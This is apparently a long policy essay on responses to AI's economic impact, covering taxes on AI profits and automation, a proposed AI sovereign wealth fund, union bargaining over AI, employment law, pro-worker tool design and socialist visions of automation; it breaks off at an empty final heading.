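A tax on profits raises money for the government but leaves the owners in control of the company. Suppose an AI company earns $30 billion on $100 billion of capital, when an ordinary return would be $10 billion. America's 21% corporate tax takes $6.3 billion. A 50% tax on only the excess profits, the $20 billion above the ordinary return, would take $10 billion and still leave the company with twice the ordinary return. But a company that spends everything it earns on new data centres may report no taxable profit and so pay neither tax.

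A tax on automation is harder to avoid, because companies owe it whether or not they make money. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) says the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest studying one version, a tax on the tokens that AI companies sell. The effect of an automation tax depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the worker. In the earlier supermarket example, a $19-an-hour machine replaces a $20-an-hour cashier. A tax of $2 an hour on the machine would save her job and cost the shop only $1 an hour. If the machine cost $2 an hour to run, the same tax would raise money but not save her job.

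American tax law currently favours automation over labour. In 2020 Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. Narrowing that gap would discourage so-so automation without requiring a legal definition of a robot.

Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed taxing the electricity that data centres use. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) prefer this to taking shares, but the tax would raise far less. American data centres used about 176 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, so a tax of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would have raised about $9 billion, or $26 a person.

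A basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, and it can be funded in different ways. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. In an American trial that Eva Vivalt and colleagues published in 2024, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than a comparison group, so the payment didn't make most of them give up work. Paying every American $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, more than half of what the federal government now spends.

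Public ownership of shares moves income and votes together, which is why Sanders prefers it to a tax in cash.

### How the government would get half of each company

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would require any company whose AI business brings in more than $200 million a year to pay a one-time 50% tax in stock. The idea comes from law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who argue in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the public sector has limited itself by collecting taxes only in cash while billionaires hold their wealth in stock.

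The company would issue new shares to the government instead of taking existing ones from shareholders. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis, gives the example of a company with 100 shares that would have to issue another 100. Someone with ten shares would keep them, but would own 5% of the company instead of 10%. The government would get half of every class of share, including those that give some founders extra votes, so a founder with 60% of the votes would drop to 30%.

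The bill defines AI business broadly, to include data centres, the chips inside them, advanced robots, and models whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia would owe half of its AI business. A maker of warehouse robots with sales of $201 million would also owe half, but one with sales of $199 million would owe nothing, which would give its owners a strong incentive not to grow.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have many businesses besides AI, so the bill gives them 90 days to separate their AI businesses from the rest. The two parts could not share directors, lend to each other or run joint ventures. This goes much further than anything the antitrust cases have achieved. Judge Brinkema thought that separating one advertising exchange from Google was too complex, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) casts doubt on whether anyone can say where a large technology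 company's AI business ends. Google's search engine, for example, now writes some of its answers with AI. The tax would be due at the deadline even if the separation wasn't finished, so the company that is supposed to pay it might not exist yet.

### The commission and its votes

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would hold the shares. Its seven members would have to use them to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors they put on company boards could pursue these goals even at the expense of profits, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

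Half of the votes is enough to block a proposal but not to pass one. But the commission would often have more than half of the votes cast, because many small shareholders don't vote. If holders of 80% of the private shares voted, the commission would have 50 votes to their 40. At most large American companies, the side with more votes can fill every seat on the board, and under the bill, the commission must elect as many directors as it can. Sanders promised the public "equal representation" in his op-ed, but the bill could give the government a majority on the board.

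A shareholder with this much power could vote to delay a dangerous model, which might slow the race that Garrison Lovely fears. But the bill bars the commission from coordinating the conduct of competing companies. Asking OpenAI and Anthropic to pause together could break that rule, and asking only one of them would let the other get ahead.

The president would choose the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. Republicans held all three posts when Sanders introduced the bill. Ritz (2026), in *Liberals Must Oppose Nationalizing AI*, asks whether the left wants to give Trump control of the country's most influential companies. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that the bill copies the Federal Reserve's independence. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only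 for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Some members of other independent agencies had similar legal protection, but in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove them while their lawsuits continued.

The alternative is for AI companies to hand over shares voluntarily, and Fortune (2026) reported White House discussions about this. Bearer-Friend and Polcz make a better point here. They expect such deals to give the public shares without votes, in return for undisclosed favours, whereas the commission would at least have to publish its votes every quarter.

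### What $7 trillion would pay

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* bases its estimate of the fund's value on current share prices. Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 342 million Americans.

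| Share prices | Value of the fund | 5% payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the June 2026 level | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $510 |
| June 2026 level | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 |
| Three times the June 2026 level | $21 trillion | $1,050 billion | $3,070 |

America's gross domestic income is roughly $32 trillion a year, so one percentage point of it is about $320 billion. The payout would slightly more than offset a one-point fall in the labour share. The share has fallen by about eight points since 1970, so the fund would restore around an eighth of what workers have lost by this measure. But it would distribute the money more equally than wages would. Raising the labour share by one point through wages would mean a raise of about 2%, worth $600 to someone earning $30,000 and $6,000 to someone earning $300,000, while the fund could send each of them $1,020.

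Alaska shows why the cheques might be smaller. Its Permanent Fund, built from oil revenue, holds $91 billion, or about $123,000 per resident, while Sanders's fund would hold about $20,500 per American. Yet Alaska's dividend for 2026 is only $1,200, because the state also uses the fund to pay for its budget. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Sanders's bill lists health care, education and housing as uses for the money alongside direct payments, and Congress would have to decide the amounts every year. Any spending on those services would leave less than $1,020 for each person's cheque.

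The fund would work best as insurance if AI companies became rich by replacing workers, since its payments would grow as wages fell. But AI might replace workers without making AI companies rich. If free models drove the price of AI down towards its cost, most of the gains would go to the businesses that used it and to their customers. AI companies' share prices could halve while translators and programmers were still losing work. A tax on excess profits in every industry would collect some of the gains that a fund of AI company shares would miss.

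### Finding the cash

Shares produce cash only when the company pays a dividend or the owner sells some. Avi-Yonah, a tax professor who supports public control, notes in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (2026) that AI companies don't usually pay dividends.

The commission could use its votes to demand dividends. But private shareholders would receive the same dividend on every share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to get $350 billion. That is roughly what all the companies in the S&P 500 paid in dividends in 2025. AI developers that need money for data centres couldn't pay nearly that much.

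Selling shares is more realistic, but the bill is unclear about whether the fund could do so. Under the bill, no payout "shall require the sale" of the fund's shares. Axios reads this as a ban on selling. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect regular sales, and the wording seems to allow them if the commission chooses to sell. If the fund sold 5% of its remaining shares every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to 30% after ten years and 18% after twenty. The payments could continue if share prices kept rising, but the public would gradually lose the control that Sanders wants.

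Bearer-Friend and Polcz also suggest borrowing against the shares. The government would keep its votes, but it would have to repay the loans even if the shares collapsed. Sanders told the Associated Press that the public would lose nothing if the AI bubble burst. The Treasury would pay nothing for the shares, but his promise holds only if the government doesn't borrow against them. Even then, people who had come to rely on the cheques would lose income.

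### Would investors leave?

R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* predicts that the bill would deter innovation and give China the lead in AI. A tax on existing companies is usually hard to escape, though investors often threaten to leave when governments raise taxes. The bill would treat a company that moved abroad as American if it kept half of its old shareholders, or if its managers and a good part of its business stayed in the United States. But founders could still start new companies abroad, in Toronto for example.

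The bigger problem is that the tax would recur whenever a company sold new shares or gave them to its staff, because it would have to give the fund an equal number for free. Suppose an AI company sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre. Because the fund would always own half the company, private shareholders would pay the whole $10 billion and get half of whatever the data centre added to the company's value. If it added $15 billion, they would get $7.5 billion and lose $2.5 billion on a project that was worth building. It would have to add more than $20 billion before they gained anything.

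A company that pays for the data centre out of profits avoids this problem, because the fund owns half of those profits too. The bill would therefore be hardest on young companies that depend on investors' money, and it would cut Google's AI business off from its search engine's profits. Sanders could fix much of this by making the fund pay for its half of any new shares, but then taxpayers would be risking money.

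Ordinary savers also own AI shares through pension funds and retirement accounts, so Axios asks whether the bill would take from the people it is meant to help. A saver with $20,000 of AI shares would lose $10,000 and gain an equal claim on a fund worth $20,500 per person. By that measure, as long as share prices fall only by half, anyone with less than about $41,000 of AI shares would gain more than they lose, and that includes most Americans.

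The courts may not allow any of this. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, cite the legal scholar Ilya Somin's view that seizing half of a company's stock is confiscation, which the Constitution forbids without compensation. Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer with a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The case helps show that a tax needn't be paid in cash. But Maryland took only a tenth of the empty shells, and a judge could easily accept that and still object to a tax that takes half of Nvidia's stock.

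### A referee with a stake in the teams

*Trump Opened the Door for Sanders's Sovereign Wealth Fund* (DeHaven, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, compares the plan to letting basketball referees own stakes in the teams. The government already regulates AI companies, buys from them and can prosecute them. If it also owned half of them, a safety rule that lowered their value by 10% would cost the fund $700 billion and every American about $100 a year, so politicians might hesitate to vote for the rule.

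Some on the left agree. Nathan Sanders and Schneier expect the fund's managers to promote chip sales as eagerly as private investors do. In *Bernie Sanders' AI "sovereign wealth fund"*, on the World Socialist Web Site, Blake (2026) calls the plan a framework for a future bailout, because a state that owned half the shares would want to prop up inflated prices. The bill appeared six days later and answers part of his objection by forbidding the use of the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company. But Congress could still use other money, or drop a regulation, to protect the payments.

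Avi-Yonah recalls the economist Dean Baker's argument that the 21% corporate tax already makes the government a partner in every profitable business. But voters don't get a cheque for their share of the tax, so few would notice if it fell by a tenth.

Norway has limited this conflict better than Sanders would. Its oil fund, worth more than $2 trillion, invests only abroad and can't own more than 10% of any listed company. It held close to 1.5% of the world's listed shares, by Blake's account, so no single industry matters much to it. The money goes into the national budget, not to Norwegians as cheques, and a guideline limits spending to about 3% of the fund's value a year. The state also directly owns two-thirds of Equinor, the main Norwegian oil company, and has kept approving new oil fields. But it has also taxed carbon since 1991, so owning an industry doesn't always stop a government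 from regulating it.

Norway's state already owned its oil, which DeHaven says makes the country a poor precedent, but much of the money in Norway's fund came from taxing private companies. Norway takes 78% of petroleum profits and lets companies deduct what they invest, and the companies have kept drilling. Norway is therefore a better precedent for a high tax on AI profits than for taking shares in AI companies. The tax revenue could go into a fund that invests broadly.

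### Whose knowledge, and whose money

Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) lists several reasons Sanders's supporters give for taking shares, including compensation for the work that AI models learned from, shareholder votes for the public and income for the welfare state. The compensation argument is the most popular and the hardest to apply. It explains why OpenAI might owe something to writers, but not why Nvidia should give up half its chip business. Ritz objects that it would also justify taking part of almost any company, since nearly all of them use publicly funded research or infrastructure. The argument from rent fits Nvidia better because it depends on what the company can charge.

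The bill says AI draws on "humanity's collective intelligence", but its fund would pay only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. Sama's workers in Nairobi, who labelled abusive text for OpenAI, would get nothing. Blake argues that AI should belong to the international working class. If the fund paid everyone in the world equally, each person would get a little over $40 a year. That would be welcome in the poorest countries, but it would not win votes for American politicians. Other governments can tax AI services sold to their own citizens without waiting for the United States, though Kenya would raise far less this way than Germany.

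### Milder funds from the left and the industry

The left-wing writer Matt Bruenig proposed an American social wealth fund in 2018. The government would gradually acquire a broad mix of assets, partly by buying them and partly through levies on companies. Every adult would own one share, which they couldn't sell, and receive an equal dividend. Bruenig's fund would take much longer to build than Sanders's, but it would pay dividends no matter which industry made the money.

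OpenAI has proposed a similar "Public Wealth Fund", partly funded by AI companies, that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* supports the fund, arguing that wealth will mostly go to those who "own the robots". OpenAI's proposal doesn't commit the company to give up any particular number of shares. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

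Sanders's bill also says that Anthropic "has proposed" a wealth fund, which overstates the company's position. Anthropic's 2025 post listed such funds among other people's ideas and said they weren't necessarily its own policies. The company went a little further in June 2026. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends training grants and wage insurance if unemployment is around 5%, and larger unemployment benefits at 10%, but it mentions basic income and wealth funds only as possibilities if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels.

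Waiting makes some sense, since nobody knows how many jobs AI will eliminate. But shares cost less before they become valuable, and their owners may be harder to tax once they are richer. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, below the rate in even Anthropic's mildest scenario, while the labour share was at a record low. Anthropic says governments should watch the labour share too, but doesn't specify in its scenarios how far it would have to fall. Alongside the framework, the company promised $350 million for research and fellowships, about 0.04% of its $965 billion valuation, whereas Sanders would take half of the company.

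### Public jobs and mandatory severance

*A Progressive Platform for Confronting the AI Threat to Jobs*, published by the competition policy website The Sling, rejects basic income and public dividends because they replace a person's pay but not their work. It instead proposes a large federal jobs programme, along with a tax on AI companies' excess profits and compulsory severance pay.

The Sling defends the tax by comparing lost jobs to pollution. It argues that an AI company that pays for unemployment will cause less of it, just as a factory that pays for its smoke will make less smoke. But a carbon tax works by charging for each tonne emitted. A tax on excess profits doesn't charge for each job lost, so a company would automate just as much and keep less of the proceeds. A tax on automation would fit The Sling's argument better. The excess-profits tax is still a good way to raise money,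 for the same reasons as any tax on rents.

The severance rule would make a company pay dismissed workers a full year's wages. Suppose a firm replaces 2,000 people earning $80,000 each with AI that costs $60 million a year. It would save $160 million a year in wages but owe the same amount in severance, leaving it $60 million worse off after the first year. By the end of the second year it would be $40 million ahead, so the rule wouldn't prevent this layoff. It would prevent layoffs that save very little, and it would give dismissed workers time to find another job.

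The rule would apply only if the company's profits were rising, it announced more than 1,000 layoffs, and it blamed AI for them on a call with investors. Lawyers would advise companies to avoid the rule by not mentioning AI on the call. Dropping the AI condition would make the rule much stronger and spare officials from deciding what caused each layoff.

Severance doesn't help people who were never hired, and the payroll data suggest that they have suffered most so far. Public jobs would help them directly. The Sling says the Trump administration eliminated about 300,000 federal positions. Restoring them at $100,000 each would cost $30 billion a year, less than a tenth of what Sanders hopes to get from his fund. The programme would need useful work and experienced supervisors, which are easier to find in understaffed schools and tax offices than in a new agency.

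## Bargaining over AI at work and steering its design

Severance and public jobs help people after an employer has replaced them. Unions want a say before the employer installs the software, and some economists want to change what software it can buy.

### The screenwriters' contract

Screenwriters in the Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, before their union reached a deal (DLA Piper, 2023). According to the guild's magazine, Written By, a company can't force a writer to use generative AI and must tell the writer if material it provides came from AI. If AI wrote the first draft, the company still can't pay the writer the lower fee for a rewrite.

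The rule on fees probably matters most. Suppose a studio pays $150,000 for an original script and $50,000 for a rewrite. Without the rule, it could generate a bad draft with AI for almost nothing, pay a writer $50,000 to fix it and save $100,000. The rule removes that saving, though the contract still lets the studio use AI.

The guild has since met every major studio and, according to Written By, has seen no evidence that they use AI to generate scripts. This is encouraging, though AI was also bad at writing scripts for much of that time. The contract protects the fee for each script but not the number of scripts, and the guild says a shrinking industry has left fewer jobs.

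The next Writers Guild of America contract, described in the guild's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, runs until May 2030. It keeps the 2023 terms and requires companies to notify the guild if they license scripts to train commercial AI systems. The guild can then ask to discuss payment, but the company doesn't have to pay. Writers are in a weak position here because the studios own the copyright to the scripts.

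Actors also ratified a four-year deal, which their leaders say protects them against synthetic performers. Dalton (2026) reports in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* that about 19% of eligible members voted. The studios had proposed the fourth year, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Four years is a long time to keep the same terms on AI, given how much AI agents improved at freelance projects in a single year.

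### Notice and job security

Politico's journalists have shown that a union can enforce such terms. Their contract requires human oversight of AI, and 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces AI that could affect their work. In 2024 Politico published AI summaries of political events on its homepage without human editing and didn't correct their errors, according to the arbitrator's findings, reported in Press Gazette. It also gave subscribers a tool that wrote policy reports. The union filed grievances that August and won in arbitration in November 2025. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* announced that neither product would return.

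The union won everything it asked for, but the ruling came 15 months after the complaint. An employer with a more profitable tool might decide that breaking the contract was worth it. The arbitrator also wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". That reasoning would not protect journalists against a more accurate tool, though the company would still have to give notice and bargain.

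Other unions have sought job security. The American teachers' union AFT (2026) quotes an agreement at Eastern Illinois University that rules out layoffs "as a direct result" of generative AI. The university could still leave a post empty when someone retires. Since the payroll data mostly show employers hiring fewer young people, guaranteeing a minimum number of staff would protect more jobs than banning layoffs. Employers will resist either measure, and Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) cites an arbitration ruling as evidence.

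### What the law requires

Most workers have no union contract, so unions have also asked for laws that cover everyone. On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act. He had vetoed an earlier version the year before. According to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which relies on reports from CNBC and The Guardian, employers may not rely solely on AI to discipline or dismiss anyone. If they rely primarily on AI, a person must check the decision against other evidence, such as a personnel file. The employer must give the worker written notice, a description of the data used and the name of someone who can explain the decision.

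Related laws ban software that predicts workers' emotions and make companies tell workers when AI caused their layoffs. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored several of the bills, declared victory. But the layoff rule has the same weakness as The Sling's severance plan, because employers have good reason not to name AI as the cause.

EU data protection law gives people a right not to face significant decisions made solely by machines, so European courts have had to decide what counts as human review. OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) describes a 2023 ruling that a decision can be automated even if a person takes part, as long as that person has no real influence on it. The same year, an Amsterdam court found that Uber's human review of decisions to remove drivers was merely symbolic. California's requirement to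 consult other evidence should help, but a manager who has to approve many dismissals quickly can open the personnel files without reading them.

The EU's AI Act adds safety requirements for most software that does a manager's job, but they fall mainly on the companies that build it. A separate directive gives platform workers the right to an explanation and a human review. Neither law fully applies yet.

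### German works councils

German workers can intervene earlier. Staff in a workplace with at least five employees can elect a works council, which is separate from the union. The employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance, and a conciliation committee with a neutral chair settles disputes. Most workplace software records what people do, so this right covers much of the AI used at work. Since 2021, a council assessing AI has also been able to call in an expert at the employer's expense.

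Virginia Doellgast and colleagues found in 2023 that worker representatives at call centres in Germany and Norway had used rights like these to limit monitoring of individuals. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*, which includes a case study of Deutsche Telekom, argues that employers gain too. It cites research showing that AI models improve when the people who use them help develop them.

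Works councils have much less power over job cuts. They can demand compensation for dismissed workers but can't forbid the dismissals. In 2024 a Hamburg court also refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they typed. Only about two in five private-sector employees in Germany have a works council.

IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* proposes some of this for Britain. Employers would have to disclose their use of AI and consult staff about it, and unions would get new bargaining rights. A levy would fund accounts that people who often change jobs could spend on union membership, training or legal help. IPPR also wants workers on company boards. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining found in 2021 that giving workers board seats in Germany didn't reduce investment but hardly raised wages either, so the seats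 may do less than IPPR hopes.

### Whole industries and shorter weeks

The Roosevelt Institute's *Democratically Deploying AI Means Letting Labor Lead* (2025) argues that workers usually get a say in AI at work too late. Its example is Ylonda Sherrod, who had worked in a call centre for 20 years when AT&T introduced an assistant that nudged her about how to talk to customers. Her union could bargain over the assistant only after AT&T had developed it. If she had been involved earlier, she might have asked for help solving customers' problems. The essay recommends that technologists called "AI impact monitors" audit such software alongside committees of workers.

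An employer that shares its savings with workers can lose business to one that doesn't. Suppose two call centres charge $10 a call and new software saves each $2 a call. One has a union contract that gives workers half of the saving, so it can cut its price to $9, but its non-union rival can charge $8. Sectoral bargaining sets terms for a whole industry, so both would have to pay workers the extra $1. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* supports sectoral standards and recommends that unions organise where exposure to AI is high and union membership is low.

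Workers can also take their share as shorter hours. If software lets 100 people do a 40-hour week's work in 32 hours, the employer can keep 80 of them and cut its wage bill by a fifth, or keep all 100 on full pay for 32 hours and save nothing. With a 36-hour week on full pay, it would need 89 people and save 11%. There may be little time to share, though, since the Danish chatbot users saved only about an hour a week in 2023 and 2024.

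In a British trial in 2022, 61 organisations tried a four-day week without cutting pay, and 56 continued with it. These employers had volunteered, so the trial is weak evidence of how reluctant ones would fare. The Roosevelt essay suggests paying employers to make jobs part-time instead of eliminating them, while public benefits replace some of the lost pay. Germany does something similar in recessions. Such subsidies work well when demand returns, but the public could end up paying indefinitely for work that AI has taken over.

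### What makes a tool "pro-worker"

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, want to change how AI tools are designed. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

They imagine three tools for aircraft mechanics, who earn about $79,000 a year in the United States. With an "automator", "any kid with a screwdriver" could service a plane by following instructions, so airlines would have no reason to pay for a mechanic's training. An "assistant" would help trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, but also help novices compete with veterans. The third tool, a training program, would teach mechanics to maintain spacecraft, which hardly anyone does yet.

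Only the training program is clearly pro-worker, because it creates demand for new expertise without exposing anyone to more competition. Technologies that only speed up existing work are ambiguous, since prices may fall faster than output rises. The definition also leaves out some very useful inventions. Acemoglu and colleagues class the pulse oximeter as ambiguous, because it lets a technician measure blood oxygen without the people who used to draw and analyse the blood.

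A Chinese delivery platform provides one of their few examples with measured results. Couriers have to phone customers to get into buildings, so couriers with hearing impairments completed fewer orders and got more bad reviews. In 2024 the platform added a chatbot that turned these couriers' text into speech and customers' speech into text, and the gap in reviews closed.

### Why firms may choose the other kind

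A firm might prefer a less productive tool if it weakens workers' bargaining power. Suppose a technician produces $100 an hour, could earn $30 elsewhere, and is paid $50 because the firm depends on their knowledge. The firm keeps $50. A new tool lowers output to $90 an hour but lets anyone do the job for $30, so the firm keeps $60. Acemoglu and Restrepo have found evidence that firms direct automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

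Developers have their own reasons to favor automation. The leading AI companies know how to build and sell it, and start-ups often hope to sell their products to those companies. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology in computer science whose highest goal is machines that outperform people at everything. But they admit that their view of where investment is going rests on anecdotes, so they haven't established the number of profitable pro-worker tools that companies are neglecting.

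They propose nine policies.

| Policy | How it would help |
|---|---|
| Focus on health care and education | Use public spending to favour tools that extend what nurses and teachers can do |
| Build AI expertise in government | Set up a team to advise agencies on buying and regulating AI |
| Direct research grants | Fund work on how people and AI can make good decisions together |
| Hold competitions | Reward tools that work, instead of specifying them in advance |
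| Even out taxes | Tax hiring and training like equipment and software |
| Enforce antitrust law | Make room for developers with other business models |
| Give workers a voice | Involve unions, and limit intrusive monitoring and untested AI |
| Protect expertise | Give people rights over the work that trains AI |
| Loosen licensing rules | Let nurses with AI tools do some of what only doctors may do now |

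Acemoglu and colleagues think the roughly $3 billion a year that the US government spent on AI research between 2022 and 2024 is enough to make a difference. That is about 1% of what four technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025, so the money would have to fund research those companies neglect.

Rights over expertise could help the call-centre agents whose best conversations trained their colleagues' AI assistant, but an agent negotiating alone has little power. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that writers, researchers and others should bargain with AI companies as groups. Governments would have to confirm that this doesn't break antitrust law, which can treat independent sellers who agree on terms as a cartel.

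### A hospital buys note-taking software

A hospital might want software that listens to appointments and drafts the doctors' notes, a job human scribes now do for some of its doctors. Paul Lukac and colleagues tested two such programs in a randomised trial at UCLA in 2025. One cut the time doctors spent on notes by about a tenth compared with doctors who had neither program, and the other made no clear difference. If this hospital did better and saved each doctor two hours a week, the software wouldn't determine who benefits from that time, just as it doesn't in Schneier and Sanders's example of the doctor.

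A contract clause could reserve one of the two hours for longer appointments, guarantee the scribes other jobs and stop managers from using the recordings to discipline staff. But it would not apply at the hospital across town.

A tax change can affect whether the hospital keeps its scribes. If the tax rates given earlier, about 25% on labour and 5% on software, are treated as additions to the price, a scribe paid $40,000 costs $50,000 and software priced at $42,000 costs $44,100. The hospital buys the software even though the scribe is cheaper before tax. With a 15% tax on both, the scribe costs $46,000 and the software $48,300, so she keeps her job. But if the software is priced at $5,000, no plausible tax change would save her job. Most American hospitals are public or non-profit and pay no corporate income tax, so the government would have to change payroll taxes to influence them.

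Procurement rules change what developers build. Government insurance programmes paid 43% of America's $4.9 trillion health bill in 2023, so few developers could ignore their conditions. Medicare, the programme for older people, could favour software that points out symptoms a doctor may have missed over software that searches the doctor's conversation with the patient for extra diagnoses to bill. States can also set limits. California's new laws restrict AI in patient care, according to CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026).

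Acemoglu and colleagues offer the HITECH Act of 2009 as a precedent. It used payments and penalties to spread electronic health records from about 10% of American hospitals to nearly all of them within a decade. But in 2016 Christine Sinsky and colleagues found that doctors spent almost two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients. Hospitals are now buying more software to cope with the records technology.

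### Weak unions, cheap replacements and foreign rivals

Unions represent only about a tenth of American workers, and Politico's contract covers just over 225 journalists. Steffens told a congressional committee that in more than 40% of union elections, workers or unions accuse the employer of breaking the law, and that employers fire activists in up to one in six elections. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* backs the PRO Act, a bill to make organising easier, but Congress has failed to pass it for years.

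Even a strong union loses power if AI can replace its members, as Partnership on AI's *Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity* (2021) warned. The screenwriters' strike hurt studios because they couldn't get scripts elsewhere. If AI can by 2030 write scripts that audiences like, the next strike will hurt studios much less.

Dockworkers on America's West Coast faced a similar problem in 1960 and bargained early. They let employers introduce machinery freely in exchange for about $29 million over five and a half years, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed wages. Containers later eliminated much of the work, but by then the dockworkers had won a share of the savings.

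Cheap replacement also threatens the case for pro-worker tools. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be better at helping experts than at replacing them, because automation has to be nearly flawless to be useful. That is true of a robotic surgeon, but an AI that often fails can still take work from people if checking its output costs little, as the earlier freelancing example showed.

Governments may also be unable to tell which tools will help workers. Acemoglu and colleagues praise an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks, but they suspect its technology differs little from that of the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They admit that the cleaners' employers might eventually use it the same way. Procurement rules therefore need to cover how employers use a tool as well as how it works, and governments should test tools in a few workplaces before subsidising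 them everywhere.

Foreign competition matters more in some industries than in others. Patients can't easily get an emergency operation in another country, so a hospital can follow strict rules without losing them, but a call centre that follows such rules may lose its contract to one in Manila. This is a good reason to start with health care and education, as Acemoglu and colleagues suggest, though doing so leaves out many of the workers most exposed to AI.

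### Planning for slow and fast AI

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies, and the Windfall Trust brought 46 people to Washington in July 2026 to find policies worth starting however AI develops. About a third came from industry, and most of the others from unions and civil society. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* describes the two versions of 2030 they considered. In the "Slow" version, AI progress slows, and more people have too few hours of work or unpredictable incomes. In the "Fast" version, AI and robotics improve quickly, jobs disappear faster than new ones appear, and the gains go mainly to people who own assets.

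According to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*, the measures with the most support in the American discussions included taxing the wealth AI creates, extending collective bargaining, making unemployment insurance more generous and greatly expanding training. Participants also wanted to build on Medicare and Social Security, because the "Fast" future might leave no time to set up anything new. Groups discussing the rest of the world favoured open models trained on local data, worker protections in public procurement, a voice for workers and better data on jobs.

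People sometimes supported a measure but expected it to work better in one future than in the other. The American groups generally wanted training in either case, but the global groups thought it mattered most if AI progressed slowly. For fast progress, the global groups leaned towards public investment and social protection. That seems wiser than relying on training, because AI may be able to do a job before a student finishes a two-year course for it. Some American participants opposed government stakes in AI companies. Many people in both discussions doubted that their proposals were big enough for the "Fast" future.

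Some groups proposed triggers that would expand unemployment insurance automatically. A trigger based on the unemployment rate might never go off in the "Slow" future, where people lose hours and income but keep their jobs. It would also have missed the fall in hiring of young Americans, which happened while unemployment stayed low. A trigger based on hours worked and on employment among people under 25 would be more likely to catch both.

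## Putting technology investment under democratic control

Better unemployment insurance would help people after companies have decided what to build. Some socialists want the public to make that decision instead. A decade ago, the most optimistic of them thought it was obvious that society should build as many machines as possible, as soon as possible.

### Full automation under public ownership

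In *Inventing the Future*, Srnicek and Williams call for full automation, a basic income, a shorter working week and an attack on the work ethic. They expect these changes to reinforce one another. Suppose an office pays its cleaners $15 an hour and a cleaning robot would cost $18 an hour. With a basic income to fall back on, the cleaners might refuse to work for less than $20, and the office would buy the robot. Balakrishnan's *Swan Song of the Ultraleft* (2022) describes their basic income as a way to speed up the end of wage labour. But unless ownership changed too, the income would depend on taxing employers who no longer needed the cleaners.

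Aaron Bastani, a British left-wing journalist, based his argument more on falling costs. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), he expected solar power, gene editing, AI and asteroid mining to make energy, food, labour and minerals so cheap that they would be hard to price in a market. He wanted the state to provide free services such as housing and transport, and public banks to finance worker-owned firms.

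His optimism about solar power has proved justified, since panels cost roughly a tenth of what they did in 2010. Asteroid mining looks much further off. NASA spent more than $1 billion on the mission that brought back 121.6 grams of rock from the asteroid Bennu in 2023. AI falls between the two. A developer can copy a model for almost nothing, but every answer uses chips and electricity, which a public owner would also have to ration.

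Williams now emphasises finance, telling Kayser-Bril that a left-wing vision of AI has to start by recognising that the industry is above all a financial enterprise. Kayser-Bril thinks state control of such a powerful technology would hardly be unusual, since European states controlled radio and television until the late 1980s. But a state that owned AI would still have to decide which models to build, just as the owner of a television station has to decide what to broadcast.

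### Two currencies and no retained profits

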